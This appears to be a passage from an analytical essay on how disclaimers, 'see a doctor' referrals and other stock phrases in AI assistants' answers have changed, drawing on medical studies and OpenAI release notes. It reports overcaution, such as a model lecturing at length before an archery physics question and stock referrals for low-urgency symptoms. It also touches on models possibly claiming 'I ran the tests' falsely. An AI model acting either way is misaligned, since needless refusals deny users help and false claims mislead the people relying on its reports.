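The years in the table refer to the models, which all answered the questions in early 2025. The older models' answers may therefore differ from what the public saw in 2022. Every model received the same questions, so a change in what people ask can't explain the trend.

The decline was less smooth than it looks in the yearly averages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from the first year, gave disclaimers in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%. If the nine models of that year count equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. By that measure, most of the drop had happened by 2024, and Google was a late exception.

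Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of these answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of the other images. Averaging the four 2025 models equally gives about 10%, so the decline for images was probably real but much smaller than reported.

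OpenAI has used preference optimization since InstructGPT, yet in the text results its models' disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. This is strong evidence that preference optimization doesn't always make assistants add more caveats. However, the study compares only finished models, so it doesn't show whether the preference stage raised or lowered the rate in any one training run.

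The researchers couldn't identify the cause, because the companies don't publish how they train models to give or omit disclaimers. They found that models better at interpreting the images tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may have dropped the warnings as they became more confident in their models, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. The consumer apps' system prompts are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers used the models through their APIs.

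### "See a doctor" survived

Advice to consult a professional, which the first study deliberately left out, remained very common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the user to see a medical professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

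Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no explicit disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second contained a direct or urgent recommendation to see a professional. Whether disclaimers seem to have vanished or to be everywhere therefore depends on which phrases one counts. The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues chose patients who described undiagnosed symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them, so a referral was often good advice.

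Some of these referrals look like stock phrases. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 77 of the questions as low urgency, meaning online advice was enough for the time being. Even for these, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 usually recommended seeing a professional outright, not just if the problem persisted. But all four models gave more urgent referrals for urgent questions.

GPT-4o made these classifications, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample of answers was moderate to substantial. The doctors more often saw the advice as conditional on the symptoms getting worse, so GPT-4o may have overstated how many referrals were automatic. The scale recorded only the strongest advice in each answer, so an answer containing both "I am not a doctor" and "go to the emergency room" counted only as an urgent referral. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict the decline in explicit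 disclaimers.

Later models often gave disclaimers when answering written questions about back pain. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, health disclaimers appeared in 207 of 250 text answers, including all those from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in only 14 of 50 answers about images. Some models that nearly always included a disclaimer in text answers never included one in image answers, although each model answered only five image questions. The same model's disclaimer rate can therefore vary widely by task, so no single figure describes its preference for disclaimers.

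### Fewer caveats in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.3 Instant as a model that would refuse less often and use fewer caveats and defensive or moralizing preambles. Users had told the company that GPT-5.2 Instant was sometimes overly cautious or preachy, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026).

In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant agrees to help with the physics, then explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target. GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight and the distance, and starts the calculation. The longer preamble wasted time and also limited what the model would do, so removing it changed safety policy as well as style.

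In another example, the newer model gives the same reassurance in different words. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, the older model begins by assuring them that "you're not broken". OpenAI presents the newer answer as free of this reassurance, but its first sentence says that many people struggle there and that it's usually not because something is wrong with them. It later adds that the cause is "Not a personal failure". Searching for "you're not broken" would therefore suggest an improvement, though a reader might see very little.

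OpenAI did not publish how often either model adds caveats. A TechRadar reporter gave both models the same five prompts and found that awkward caveats had not completely vanished (*These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*). Five prompts are too few to measure a change in frequency, and OpenAI's examples can't measure it either, because the company chose them to illustrate the improvement.

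The new model had its own stock closers. Its sample answer about baseball ends with "If you want, I can also explain" and a hint at an interesting signal about the sport's future. Thirteen days after the release, OpenAI announced an update to reduce such teasers, including the phrase "If you want…". These offers might earn reward because they sound helpful or because they keep people chatting, but both explanations are guesses, since OpenAI didn't name a cause.

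In the Claude Fable 5.1 prompt quoted by Willison, Anthropic also tells the model to keep disclaimers brief and devote most of the response to the main answer. This is less strict than Kimi K2's rule against hedges and disclaimers because it allows short, useful warnings.

### Claims that an answer can be trusted

Outsiders can easily notice "Great question!", but they can't tell from an answer alone whether "I ran the tests" is true. A developer can check the claim against a record of what the model did. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch.

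Accuracy measurements don't fill this gap. In OpenAI's tests on medicine, law and finance, GPT-5.3 Instant produced 26.8% fewer hallucinations than earlier models when using web search and 19.7% fewer without it. These tests measured whether the facts were right, but a model can lie or tell the truth about having checked a fact whether or not the fact is right.

The Fable 5.1 prompt instructs Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that an honest assistant doesn't need them and they sound insincere. Willison describes their use as a common complaint about Claude. Like a claim of success, these words are a request for trust that gives the reader nothing to check. GPT-5.3 Instant uses similar language in its answer about dating, which has a section headed "Honest answer".

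Preference training might have encouraged this vocabulary, much as training with a lie detector seems to have encouraged "I must disclose". But no published test shows whether raters or reward models favor "honestly". The complaints show only that some users dislike it now, perhaps because they have seen it so often.

### Prompts, settings and users

How often a phrase appears in a product depends on more than the trained model. In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. That personality had produced two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, so removing it could cut the total by about that much without any retraining. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet OpenAI found that it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even outside that personality. The removed setting can't explain this increase, which fits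 the company's finding that the habit had entered the training data.

Someone without access to the company's records would have seen only a fall followed by a rise. They might have wrongly attributed the fall to better training and the rise to a new reward.

Users also affect how often a stock phrase appears. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. Suppose an assistant includes a comforting phrase in 30% of answers to personal questions and 2% of all others. If personal questions grow from 5% to 20% of all questions, the share of answers containing the phrase rises from 3.4% to 7.6%, even though the model responds to each kind of question as before. People can also choose a warmer personality in the settings or write their own instructions.

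Asking a fixed set of questions through the API, as both medical studies did, removes most of these influences. The remaining differences are between one trained model and the next, and can come from new pretraining text, example answers, raters and rewards all at once. Companies don't always know which of these matters, or exactly what has changed. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it reported that users tended to prefer the new version but said it was still working out how to measure and describe such differences in detail.
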